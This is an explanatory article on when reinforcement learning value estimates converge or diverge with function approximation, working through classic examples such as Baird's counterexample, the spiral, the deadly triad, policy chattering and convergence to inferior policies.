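# Convergent reinforcement learning with nonlinear function approximation, and what it means for the reliability of learned policies

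## What a reinforcement learner estimates and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical reward that follows each one. Most of its methods estimate how much reward lies ahead and correct that estimate with experience. The question of convergence is whether the estimate eventually settles and, if so, on what. Papers from the early 1990s answered this question for problems small enough that the agent can store one number per situation. Larger problems need a function approximator, which replaces the table of numbers with a parameterised function. Today this is usually a neural network, which is nonlinear in its parameters. No general convergence theorem exists for nonlinear approximators. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference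 Learning*, noted that even proximal policy optimisation, the method most practitioners try first, lacked a convergence proof with them.

### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the past affects the next step only through the current state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go home and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.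 A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the robot's policy could be to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low.

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and in a task without an end it must be below 1 to keep the sum of discounted rewards finite. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) also interprets γ as a survival probability, with the agent behaving as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

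Since both the policy and the environment may be random, the agent works with expected returns. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Q is more convenient than V for choosing actions because the agent can simply take the action with the highest estimate, a rule called the greedy policy.

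Reinforcement learning involves two tasks, policy evaluation and control. In policy evaluation, the policy is fixed and the learner only has to find its values. In control, the learner has to find a good policy, ideally one with the optimal values V\* and Q\*. Control is harder to analyse because the policy changes whenever the estimates do, which in turn changes the values the learner is trying to estimate. A convergence proof for policy evaluation therefore does not by itself establish convergence for control.

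### Why a table of values settles

The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. The Bellman operator T turns this identity into a procedure, by replacing any guess V with the right-hand side:

(TV)(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and the action comes from π. The true value function V^π is the one guess that T leaves unchanged. For control, the operator takes the best next action instead of the policy's own:

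(TQ)(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over a′

Both operators are contractions, which means that they bring any two guesses closer together. Suppose two tables U and V differ by at most D in any state. If we apply T to both and subtract the results, the rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between the tables at the next states. An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the new tables differ by at most γD. The maximum in the control version preserves this bound, because the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. If U holds the true values, T leaves it unchanged, so each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ.

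With γ = 0.9, a state that always leads back to itself with a reward of 1 has a true value of 10, so a first guess of 0 has an error of 10. Applying T once gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, an error of 9. The next two applications give 1.9 and 2.71, with errors of 8.1 and 7.29. It takes 44 applications to bring the error below 0.1. Convergence in this sense is certain but can be slow. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, and it takes 688 applications to bring the error below 0.1 from a guess of 0.

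T requires the transition probabilities, and a learner normally sees only individual transitions. Temporal difference (TD) learning uses them one at a time. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small step size. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, and its expected value at a given state is the Bellman error. The target r + γV(s′) contains the learner's own estimate of a later state. This is bootstrapping. Q-learning, the best-known method for control, does the same with the best next action:

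Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three states in which stepping out at the bottom earns a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1. The first episode to reach the exit sets the value of moving down from the last state to 1 and leaves every other value at 0. The second episode sets the value of moving down from the middle state to 0.9, and the third sets the value for the top state to 0.81. Information about the reward travels backwards, here by one state per episode, because each state's estimate is updated using the estimate for the next state.

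When Q-learning stores its values in a table, it converges to Q\* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The usual conditions on the step sizes are that their sum is infinite, so that the learner can recover from any starting guess, and that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the noise of single transitions averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

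### From a table to a neural network

A table is hopeless when the state is a camera image. The learner then uses a function V(s; w) with parameters w, and TD learning becomes

w ← w + α[r + γV(s′; w) − V(s; w)]∇V(s; w)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w, the direction in which the estimate rises fastest. This looks like ordinary gradient descent on a squared error, and if the target were a constant it would be. But the target depends on w too. Full gradient descent on the squared TD error would replace ∇V(s; w) by ∇V(s; w) − γ∇V(s′; w), and the update above leaves the second term out. Sutton and Barto therefore call it a semi-gradient method: it takes into account how a change in w affects the estimate and ignores how the same change affects the target.

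The omission rules out the easiest way to prove that the method converges. Convergence proofs for gradient descent normally rely on the objective decreasing on average with each small step. A semi-gradient update does not, in general, follow the gradient of any fixed objective, so there may be no quantity that decreases. A learner could avoid the problem by waiting until the end of each episode and using the actual return as its target. This is true gradient descent, and with suitably shrinking steps it converges to a local optimum, but the returns are noisy. Sutton and Barto still consider bootstrapping often preferable, because it typically learns much faster and can learn during the episode.

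The parameterised form of Q-learning has the same structure:

w ← w + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w)]∇Q(s, a; w)

The contraction argument does not cover learning with shared parameters. In a table, correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged, but with shared parameters, a correction at s also changes the estimate at s′, and with it the target used for the correction. Applying T to V(s; w) may also give values that no setting of w produces, so the learner must use a nearby function that it can represent. This substitution can increase the error by more than the factor γ reduces it, and in known examples the parameters grow without bound.

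Three families of methods recur in this literature. The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a deep neural network. It is trained on stored past transitions, and a delayed copy of the network computes the targets. DQN became famous for playing Atari games from screen images. A policy gradient method gives the policy its own parameters and adjusts them along an estimated gradient of the expected return. An actor-critic method is a policy gradient method that also learns a value function (the critic) and uses it to guide updates to the policy (the actor).

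The source of the data also matters. Data are on-policy if they come from the policy the learner is trying to evaluate or improve, and off-policy if they come from another, such as an older version of the agent, a more exploratory policy, or a human demonstrator. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. SARSA, an on-policy method, differs only in using the action the agent actually takes. The difference is harmless when values are stored in a table. With an approximator, it affects which states get the most corrections, and the classical convergence proof for TD learning with a linear approximator requires the learner to correct states as often as the policy visits them.

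### What "converges" can mean

Authors use "convergence" for results of very different strength. The weakest is that the parameters stay bounded, meaning they never grow past some constant. For Q-learning with a linear approximator, even this was in doubt for decades, until Meyn proved it in 2024 for an agent that picks actions at random, with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values. The proof requires the agent to scale the estimates down as the parameters grow, before computing the probabilities, so that large parameters don't make its choices increasingly deterministic. Many other proofs assume that the algorithm keeps the parameters bounded by pulling them back into a fixed region whenever they leave it. This prevents divergence, but the parameters could still cycle inside the region forever.

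Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) extended Meyn's result in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* by showing that the parameters settle into a region at a known rate, which is slightly more informative. Their bound on the expected squared size of the parameters is the sum of a term that depends on the starting point and fades with time, and a constant that depends on the discount factor, the numbers of states and actions, and the sizes of the rewards and features. The same paper proves that the expected squared error of tabular Q-learning goes to zero under a similar rule for choosing actions, so the estimates reach Q\*. With the linear approximator, the theorem guarantees only that the parameters settle into a ball around the origin, and two points in that ball can have quite different greedy policies.

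For methods that follow the gradient of an objective, the typical theorem is that the gradient goes to zero. If the parameters also converge, they converge to a stationary point, where small changes to them make no first-order difference to the objective. That point may be the best setting, only a local optimum, or a saddle. But the parameters may never settle. For example, the gradient of e^(−w) goes to zero as w goes to infinity. A vanishing gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that the parameters stay bounded, although in practice it is usually more informative than boundedness.

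In other results, the parameters themselves approach a fixed point, where the expected update is zero. In the linear case, the TD update, averaged over transitions, moves the parameters w by α(b − Aw), where the vector b and the matrix A depend on the features, the rewards and how often each state comes up. This update is zero at w = A⁻¹b. On-policy data make A positive definite, so the average update always has a component pointing towards that fixed point. Gallici and colleagues show that, in the nonlinear case, the expected squared distance to a fixed point goes to zero if the matrix of derivatives of the expected update is negative definite throughout a bounded parameter region. Off-policy data can break this condition, and so can the curvature of the network, which adds a term that is absent in the linear case.

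Convergence is harder to guarantee for control, because the maximum selects different actions as w changes. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo and colleagues, 2008) gives conditions under which linear Q-learning converges with probability one. According to Liu and colleagues, these conditions include a strong assumption that the policy collecting the data is already close to optimal. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats the update as a system that switches between matrices. If every long product of those matrices shrinks, the parameters approach a unique fixed point, and the paper bounds the error after any finite number of steps.

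A fixed point may still be a poor estimate. For the linear on-policy case, Sutton and Barto bound the mean squared error of the values, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. At the TD fixed point, this error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the approximator could achieve. That factor is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If the features are bad, even the smallest achievable error is large. Gallici and colleagues likewise note that their convergence result does not imply correct values.

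The strongest claim is that the learned policy is optimal, or nearly so. Accurate value estimates help, but the size of their error does not by itself determine whether the policy chooses well. Suppose two actions have true values of 10.0 and 9.9, and the estimates are 9.8 and 9.9. No estimate is off by more than 0.2, yet the greedy policy picks the wrong action. If it loses 0.1 at every step, the total discounted loss is 1 when γ is 0.9. Estimates of 110.0 and 109.9 are off by 100 but lead to the right choice. Sutton and Barto concede that the value function with the least squared error is not necessarily the best one for finding a better policy, and that it is unclear what to aim for instead.

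Theorems also differ in whether they cover the final parameters or those from earlier in training. Many proofs about gradient methods bound the average squared gradient over all of training, which is equivalent to bounding the expected squared gradient at an update chosen uniformly at random. Such a bound does not cover the final network. Other results cover the average of all the parameter vectors, which can converge even when the parameters do not. For example, if a parameter alternates between +1 and −1, its average approaches 0, but the parameter stays at distance 1 from 0. The theorem of Gallici and colleagues covers the last iterate in the limit of endless training, as does the tabular result of Liu and colleagues.

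Lastly, a convergence result can depend heavily on its assumptions. Liu and colleagues list the modifications and assumptions in earlier analyses of linear Q-learning: delayed targets, stored data, forced boundedness, penalties on large parameters, and independent samples. One analysis required features that are all 0 or 1 and do not overlap, which amounts to grouping states and actions and keeping a table with one entry per group.

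Whether training settled matters to someone who relies on a policy because they are using one set of parameters, normally those the network had when training stopped. If training had settled, the exact stopping time makes little difference, and a test of a slightly earlier version is good evidence about the final one. If it had not, another thousand updates might have produced a policy that acts differently in some states, so each version needs its own test. A learner may also settle on a bad policy, and none of the results above covers a faulty sensor or a person who tampers with the agent's inputs. Sutton and Barto say that in many cases of interest there is no guarantee of ending up even within a bounded distance of an optimum, so the evidence that a policy is fit for use has to come largely from testing it.

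## How bootstrapped value estimates diverge

A semi-gradient update moves an estimate towards a target that depends on the same parameters, so the target moves too. The gap between them closes if the target moves less than the estimate, but three small problems from the literature show how it can widen. In all three, the policy is fixed and every reward is zero, so the true value of every state is 0 and any growth in the estimates comes from the updates alone. The fixed policy also rules out the difficulties that the maximum over actions can cause in Q-learning.

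### Two states and one parameter

The smallest example comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook. A single parameter w gives the estimates for two states, w for the first and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second with a reward of 0, so the TD error there is γ·2w − w, and the gradient of the estimate is 1. An update at the first state gives

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

The factor in brackets exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, it is 1.08, and 100 updates make w about 2,200 times as large. A smaller step size only slows this growth, which takes about 970 updates with α = 0.01. Shrinking the step size over time does not help either if the step sizes satisfy the usual condition that their sum is infinite, because w still grows without bound.

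Lecture slides by Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, use w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The estimate for the first state is 10 and its target is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. One update raises w to 10.98, which raises the target to 21.74. The estimate has risen by 0.98 and the target by 1.94, so the error has grown.

Now suppose the learner also updates the second state, from which the episode ends with a reward of 0. The TD error there is 0 − 2w and the gradient is 2, so this update changes w by −4αw. One update at each state, both computed from the same w, gives

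w ← [1 + α(2γ − 5)]w

Since γ is below 1, 2γ − 5 is negative. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.68, and w shrinks quickly toward 0. An on-policy learner gets this correction because every visit to the first state leads to a visit to the second. With small steps and γ = 0.9, w grows on average only if the first state gets more than five times as many updates as the second.

Off-policy data can produce that imbalance. An off-policy method multiplies each update by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the policy being evaluated divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data. If the data-gathering policy always leaves the second state by an action that the evaluated policy never takes, the weight is 0 and the second state gets no correction. A stored data set that contains transitions only from the first state has the same effect.

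The example can also be shown geometrically, with the two estimates as a point in the plane. The representable value functions form the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The Bellman operator T takes the point (w, 2w) to (2γw, 0), which is (1.8w, 0) at γ = 0.9. T is a contraction, and here it reduces the largest error from 2w to 1.8w. But the new point is off the line, so the learner has to project it back. If only the first state counts, the best fit is (1.8w, 3.6w), which raises the largest error to 3.6w. If both states count equally, the best fit is (0.36w, 0.72w). The two cases use the same T and differ only in how the projection weights the states.

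### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. In the two-state example, removing any one of them prevents divergence. With a table instead of function approximation, an update at the first state doesn't change the second state's entry, so the first state's estimate approaches a fixed target. Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, which is 0, and each update at the first state multiplies w by 1 − α. With on-policy data, the second state is updated as often as the policy visits it.

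With linear approximators, value estimates generally diverge only when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training are all combined. With nonlinear approximators, they can diverge even when only two of the three are present, as the third example will show.

### Baird's counterexample

Baird's counterexample, published in *Residual Algorithms* (1995), avoids two possible objections to the two-state example, which gives one state too few updates and has fewer parameters than states. Sutton and Barto's version has seven states and eight weights. The estimated value is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states (i = 1, …, 6) and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. In every state, the "solid" action leads to the seventh state, and the "dashed" action leads to one of the first six at random.

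The policy that gathers the data takes the dashed action with probability 6/7 and the solid one with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. The policy under evaluation always takes the solid action. Dashed transitions therefore get an importance weight of 0 and solid ones a weight of 7. On average, the learner updates each state's estimate towards the right target, which is γ times the estimate for the seventh state. The distribution of states is still off-policy, because the policy under evaluation would go to the seventh state and stay there.

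Setting every weight to 0 gives the true values, which are all 0, and the eight weights can represent any other assignment of values to the seven states. Yet the weights grow. Sutton and Barto start with w₇ = 10, the other weights at 1, and γ = 0.99, so the first six estimates are 3 and the seventh is 12. The TD error is 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88 in each of the first six states and −0.12 in the seventh. Six large positive errors push up the shared weight w₈, and only one small negative error pushes it down. But w₈ counts once in each of the first six estimates and twice in the seventh, on which all the targets depend. In units of α/7, an average update raises each of the first six estimates by about 89 and their common target by about 105, so the gap widens even though the update includes every state.

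The weights grow even without sampling noise. If each update is exactly the average update, with a step size of 0.01, the weights grow about elevenfold every 1,000 updates in the long run. For small step sizes, the values diverge if γ is above 15/17 (about 0.88) and shrink to 0 if it is below.

On-policy data would prevent the divergence. The learner would then correct only the seventh state, whose target is always slightly below its estimate, and that estimate would fall slowly to 0. Solving for weights that match all seven targets exactly at every round would also prevent it. Since the weights can represent any set of values, this would be the same as applying T to a table. The divergence in Baird's example therefore comes from the small gradient steps, which spread each correction across states through the shared weight, and not from projection onto a poor set of functions, as it did with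 w and 2w.

### Why linear on-policy learning converges

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) explained when bootstrapped value estimates can and cannot diverge with a linear approximator. The argument depends on measuring the distance between two value functions as the square root of their average squared difference, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run.

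In this measure, T shrinks the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times its original size. T replaces the difference at each state with γ times an average of the differences at the next states. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the next states have the same long-run frequencies as the current ones, so averaging cannot increase the distance. The functions that a linear approximator can represent form a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Projecting two value functions onto this subspace replaces each with its nearest point there, which never moves them further apart as long as "nearest" uses the same measure. Applying T and then projecting is therefore still a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point.

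A TD learner takes small steps and never computes the projection, but because of the contraction, its average on-policy update always points partly towards the fixed point w\*. The component in that direction is at least proportional to (1 − γ) times the squared distance between the value functions at w and w\*. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy conclude that the parameters converge to w\* with probability one if the chain of states has unique long-run frequencies that are all positive, the features are linearly independent, and the step sizes shrink at the usual rate.

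The theorem covers the TD(λ) family of methods, in which λ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead the target extends before bootstrapping. TD(0) is the ordinary one-step update, while TD(1) uses complete returns. The error bound at the fixed point has a factor of (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), which is 1/(1 − γ) for TD(0). With γ = 0.9, this factor falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 5.5 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1. A larger λ therefore gives a tighter bound, though Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that learning is often faster with smaller values in experiments.

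The argument fails for off-policy data because the updates weight states by how often they occur in the data, while T is guaranteed to contract only when the weights are the long-run frequencies of the policy under evaluation. In Baird's example, the data weight all seven states equally. If two value functions differ by 1 in the seventh state and agree elsewhere, then after one application of T they differ by 0.99 in every state, because every state leads to the seventh. The equally weighted distance between them has grown by a factor of about 2.6, even though the largest single difference has shrunk. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse, that if the learner draws states from a fixed distribution that ignores the dynamics, then for discount factors in a suitable range TD(0) diverges on some chain with some linear approximator.

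### The spiral

The third example, from the same paper, keeps the data on-policy but replaces the flat subspace with a curve. Three states form a ring. At each step the chain stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the next state, always in the same direction, so it visits all three equally often. A single parameter w determines all three estimates. They always sum to 0, so each value function is a point in a plane, with the true values at the origin. As w increases, the point spirals slowly outwards around the origin. A small constant ε sets how fast the spiral opens. With ε = 0.05, each full turn takes the point about 44% further from the origin.

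In this plane, T rotates a point by 60 degrees about the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by γ/2, which is a strong contraction. With γ = 0.9, a point at distance 1 has its target at distance 0.45. Values stored in a table and updated towards their targets would spiral inwards.

The one-parameter learner can only move along its curve. Seen from the point at distance 1, the target lies 0.775 further in and 0.39 to the side. The curve runs almost at right angles to the inward direction. For a small increase in w, the point moves sideways by 0.866 times that amount and outwards by 0.05 times that amount. The average update therefore has the sign of

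0.39 × 0.866 − 0.775 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30

which is positive, so w increases. The pull inwards is twice as strong as the pull to the side, but the curve hardly lets the learner act on it. The step takes the point a little further out, where the picture is the same at a larger scale, and both w and the estimates go to infinity. The curve does contain much better value functions. Its inner turns come as close to the origin as one likes, and reaching them only requires decreasing w.

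With ε = 0, the curve would be a circle. The estimates would stay bounded but cycle around it forever without converging.

So bootstrapping with a nonlinear approximator can diverge even without off-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the average update and did not give a full proof for the noisy algorithm. They described the approximator as somewhat contrived and the example as a reason to be cautious about nonlinear approximators, not to rule them out. They left open whether a neural network could behave this way.

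### What makes a spiral possible

*Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (Brandfonbrener and Bruna, 2019) studies that question, also for the average on-policy update in the limit of very small steps. Convergence depends on the environment as well as the approximator. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from any state s to any state s′ as often as from s′ to s. Yann Ollivier proved in 2018 that on a reversible chain the average TD(0) update is true gradient descent, so it moves toward a local optimum whatever the approximator. The ring in the spiral example is far from reversible because the chain moves around it in only one direction.

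Brandfonbrener and Bruna added backward moves to the ring while keeping the spiral approximator. The estimates converged when the probability of moving backwards was high enough. On the original ring, they also converged when the target used three steps of actual reward before bootstrapping. Three steps suffice because three turns of 60 degrees put the target directly across the origin from the current point, which leaves no sideways pull to drive w upwards.

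The same paper generalizes the spiral example. It proves that if the average tabular update on a chain rotates the errors as well as shrinking them (technically, if its matrix has a complex eigenvalue), then some nonlinear approximator diverges on that chain from every starting point. These approximators are also artificial, but any convergence theorem for nonlinear TD learning needs an assumption that excludes them.

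One such assumption, which holds for many neural networks, is that the function is homogeneous. This means that multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Networks built only from weights and rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, are homogeneous. Such a network can always shrink all its estimates in proportion by shrinking its weights, so the inward pull, which is wasted in the spiral, always has a direction in which it can act. Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that the estimates of these networks keep returning to within a distance of R/(1 − γ) from zero, where R is the root-mean-square expected reward, and so cannot diverge to infinity.

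That is a modest guarantee. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99 the distance is 100, which is also the best general bound on the error of predicting 0 everywhere. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the estimates stay within this distance once they reach it. Adding a linear part to the network gives a more useful bound. The estimates then keep returning to within 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the linear features could achieve, twice the factor for linear TD(0). The result doesn't cover sampling noise, finite step sizes or off-policy data, but it is consistent with experiments on deep Q-learning, in which outright divergence is rare.

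### A test for stability

The convergence condition of Gallici and colleagues covers both sources of divergence. The expected update g(w) is the average of the TD error times the gradient of the value estimate, and J is the Jacobian of g, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to w. The condition requires J to be negative definite, meaning that v·Jv is negative for every nonzero vector v. J has the same role here as the matrix of second derivatives of the objective in ordinary optimisation.

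With δ for the TD error, x for the current state and action, and x′ for the next ones, differentiating g gives two terms:

v·Jv = {γE[(v·∇Q(x′))(v·∇Q(x))] − E[(v·∇Q(x))²]} + E[δ v·∇²Q(x)v]

For state values, V replaces Q. The part in braces is the off-policy term. It compares how far the target moves with how far the estimate moves: v·∇Q(x) is the rate at which the estimate at x changes when the parameters move in direction v, and v·∇Q(x′) is the same rate for the next state. With on-policy data, x and x′ have the same long-run distribution, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the first average by γ times the second. The term is then never positive, and it is negative in every direction that changes the estimates. With off-policy data, the estimate may be far more sensitive to w at the next states than at the current ones, and the term can then be positive.

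The last part, the nonlinear term, contains the second derivatives ∇²Q, which measure how the function curves as the parameters change and are zero for a linear approximator. Each is multiplied by the TD error, so curvature can cause harm only where the estimates are still wrong, and the term vanishes when the Bellman error is zero in every state.

The values below use γ = 0.9 in the first and last examples and γ = 0.99 in Baird's. In Baird's example, the direction v changes only the shared weight w₈. The spiral has ε = 0.05, and its entries are in units of one third of the squared distance from the origin.

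| Example | Off-policy term | Nonlinear term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| w and 2w, first state only | +0.80 | 0 | +0.80 |
| w and 2w, both states equally often | −1.60 | 0 | −1.60 |
| Baird | +0.83 | 0 | +0.83 |
| Spiral | −0.58 | +0.61 | +0.03 |

In the two-state example, the next state's estimate changes twice as fast as the current state's, which gives 2γ − 1 when the second state gets no updates. Baird's example fails for the same reason, because w₈ counts double in the state that supplies every target. In the spiral example, on-policy data guarantee that the off-policy term has the right sign, but the curvature term slightly outweighs it. The sum of the two terms gets closer to 0 as the spiral opens more slowly, and they cancel exactly on a circle.

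*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for linear approximators that is easier to picture. The average update is stable if, for every representable function, the root-mean-square size at the states the learner updates is larger than γ times the root-mean-square size at the states that follow them. Baird's example fails this condition. When w₈ is 1 and the other weights are 0, the size is about 1.2 at the updated states and 2 at the next ones, and 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 is still larger than 1.2. The condition is easier to meet when the data are closer to what the policy under evaluation would generate.

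A learner can fail the criterion of Gallici and colleagues without diverging. In Baird's example with γ = 0.8, the sum for w₈ is still positive, at 0.4, yet under small average updates the values shrink to 0. The criterion requires every small step to reduce the distance to the fixed point, but a stable learner may move away for a while before it returns.

This condition is also hard for a neural network to meet. If the Jacobian is negative definite throughout a convex region, the region contains at most one fixed point. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. If the two units differ at a fixed point, swapping them therefore gives a second fixed point, and the Jacobian cannot be negative definite throughout any convex region that contains both.

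## How choosing the best action makes the policy oscillate

The examples of divergence all had a fixed policy. In control, the policy changes along with the estimates, which causes problems even when the estimates stay bounded. A value estimate normally varies smoothly with the parameters, but the greedy action stays the same until another action's estimate overtakes its own, and then it changes abruptly.

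### How a small update flips the policy

Take a single state with two actions, left and right, and let two parameters determine both estimates:

Q(left) = w₁, Q(right) = 2w₁ + w₂

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.01, the estimates are 1.00 for left and 0.99 for right, so the greedy policy goes left. Suppose the episode ends after either action, left earns 1.2 and right earns 0.9, and the step size is 0.1.

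The agent goes left and gets a TD error of 0.2, which raises w₁, and with it the estimate for left, to 1.02. The estimate for right rises to 1.03, because w₁ counts twice in it. So the agent goes right and gets a TD error of −0.13, which lowers w₁ to 0.994 and w₂ to −1.023. The estimates are now 0.994 for left and 0.965 for right, so the greedy policy goes left again. The policy has reversed twice, although no update changed either parameter by more than 0.026.

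Here the flips eventually stop, because w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = −1.5 fit both rewards exactly and every update brings the parameters closer to those values. In a longer problem, a flip also sends the agent to different states, which changes the data. If the targets are full returns, they change too, because the agent follows a different path. The maximum in the Q-learning target changes continuously, because the two estimates are equal when they cross, but afterwards it follows a different action's estimate and so depends on the parameters differently. A flip can therefore produce the errors that cause the next flip. Some algorithms, including SBEED, avoid the abrupt switch between actions by smoothing the maximum.

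### Chattering

SARSA with a linear approximator can switch back and forth between policies forever. For any fixed policy, SARSA's average update moves the parameters towards that policy's TD fixed point. But each of two policies may have its fixed point in the region where the other is greedy. As the parameters move towards one fixed point, they cross into the other policy's region, and the updates then move them back. Geoffrey Gordon described this behaviour in 1996 and called it chattering. His agent was ε-greedy, meaning that it took a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

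Gordon later proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that SARSA may chatter but cannot diverge if the policy changes only between episodes. Within an episode, the average update moves the parameters closer to the current policy's fixed point. A finite problem has finitely many greedy policies, so some sphere contains all their fixed points. Far enough outside that sphere, the average update points inwards for every one of these policies. Under the usual step-size conditions, the parameters therefore converge to a bounded region with probability one.

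This region can be very large. A problem with 10 states and two actions has 1,024 greedy policies, and the proof has to allow for the fixed points of all of them. Gordon conceded that the bound gives little reason to think SARSA's estimates are useful. He expected much tighter bounds to be possible when only a few policies are ever greedy after an initial period.

### Convergence to the worst policy

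Boundedness also does not determine how good the policies in the region are. Young and Sutton (2020) examined this in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, using three small problems with the same layout. From the start state A, going left leads through B and then D, and going right leads through C and then E. The episode then ends on either path. Rewards are not discounted, and the first step earns none. The approximator stores one shared number for B and E and another for C and D.

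The learner uses approximate policy iteration. It fits the true values of the current policy as closely as it can, using only the states that this policy visits, and then switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to the fitted values. It fits to full returns, without bootstrapping.

In the worst of the three cases, the left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. The right path gives −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The true values are therefore 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E.

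Suppose the learner starts with the better policy and goes right. It visits C and E, and fits both exactly by setting the C–D number to 2 and the B–E number to 3. At A, it now estimates that going right to C is worth 2. The learner has not visited B, but B shares its number with E, so going left to B appears to be worth 3. The learner switches to left, visits B and D, and sets the B–E number to 0 and the C–D number to −1. Left now appears to be worth 0 and right −1, so the learner never switches back.

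Randomly mixing the two actions doesn't help. If the policy goes right with probability ρ, the best fit is 3ρ for B and E and 3ρ − 1 for C and D. Left appears better by 1 for every ρ, although it is worse by 2.

The other two problems differ only in the order of the rewards along the paths:

| Problem | True values of B, D, C, E | Estimates for left and right after going left | After going right | Result |
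|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Switches every time |
| Two fixed points | 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps whichever policy it has |
| Worst case | 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

In every row, the approximator can represent the values along either path without error, and going right is optimal. The learner fails because it fits values only on the path it takes, while the greedy choice also depends on the path it avoids. This failure does not require off-policy data, bootstrapping or a nonlinear approximator.

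A policy that varies smoothly with the estimates has at least one fixed point, because a continuous map from a closed ball into itself leaves some point unchanged. In the oscillation problem, the estimates for left and right are equal when ρ = 1/2, and a smooth policy can settle near that point. Its expected return there is 1, half the optimum. In the worst case, smoothing changes little, because left has the higher estimate everywhere.

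Young and Sutton also ran three incremental algorithms, 30 times each: Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, one with full returns and one with TD(0). Q-learning oscillated in the first problem, while both actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture. In the worst case, all three consistently converged to the inferior policy. Q-learning first moved towards the better policy, then away from it as its estimates became more accurate.

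Neural networks can fail in the same way if they are too small. Young and Sutton trained DQN on versions of these problems in which each state was a random point from its own interval on a line. With four hidden units, the agent reached good performance on all three problems, though very slowly in the worst case. With two hidden units, it usually converged to the inferior policy in the worst case, but kept oscillating in 7 of 30 runs. In the problem with two fixed points, however, even the smaller network always found the better policy eventually.

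Modern networks can be much larger than the games they learn to play, so this problem may matter less for them. An Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a network with a million parameters takes up about 4,000 kilobytes. Young and Sutton reply that agents will often have to act in worlds far larger than themselves, and that even a large network never fits its values perfectly.

### What is proved for linear Q-learning

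Gordon's proof relies on every on-policy update shrinking the same ordinary distance, so that no update can undo the progress of another. Off-policy updates lack this property, so the proof doesn't extend to Q-learning. Suppose one update halves both coordinates of the error and then adds twice the old second coordinate to the first, while another does the same with the coordinates exchanged. Repeating either one brings the error to zero, but alternating them can multiply it by about 4.5 every two steps. Checking that learning would be stable under each greedy policy separately is therefore not enough. This is why *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* requires every long product of update matrices to shrink, which happens when a quantity called the joint spectral radius is below 1.

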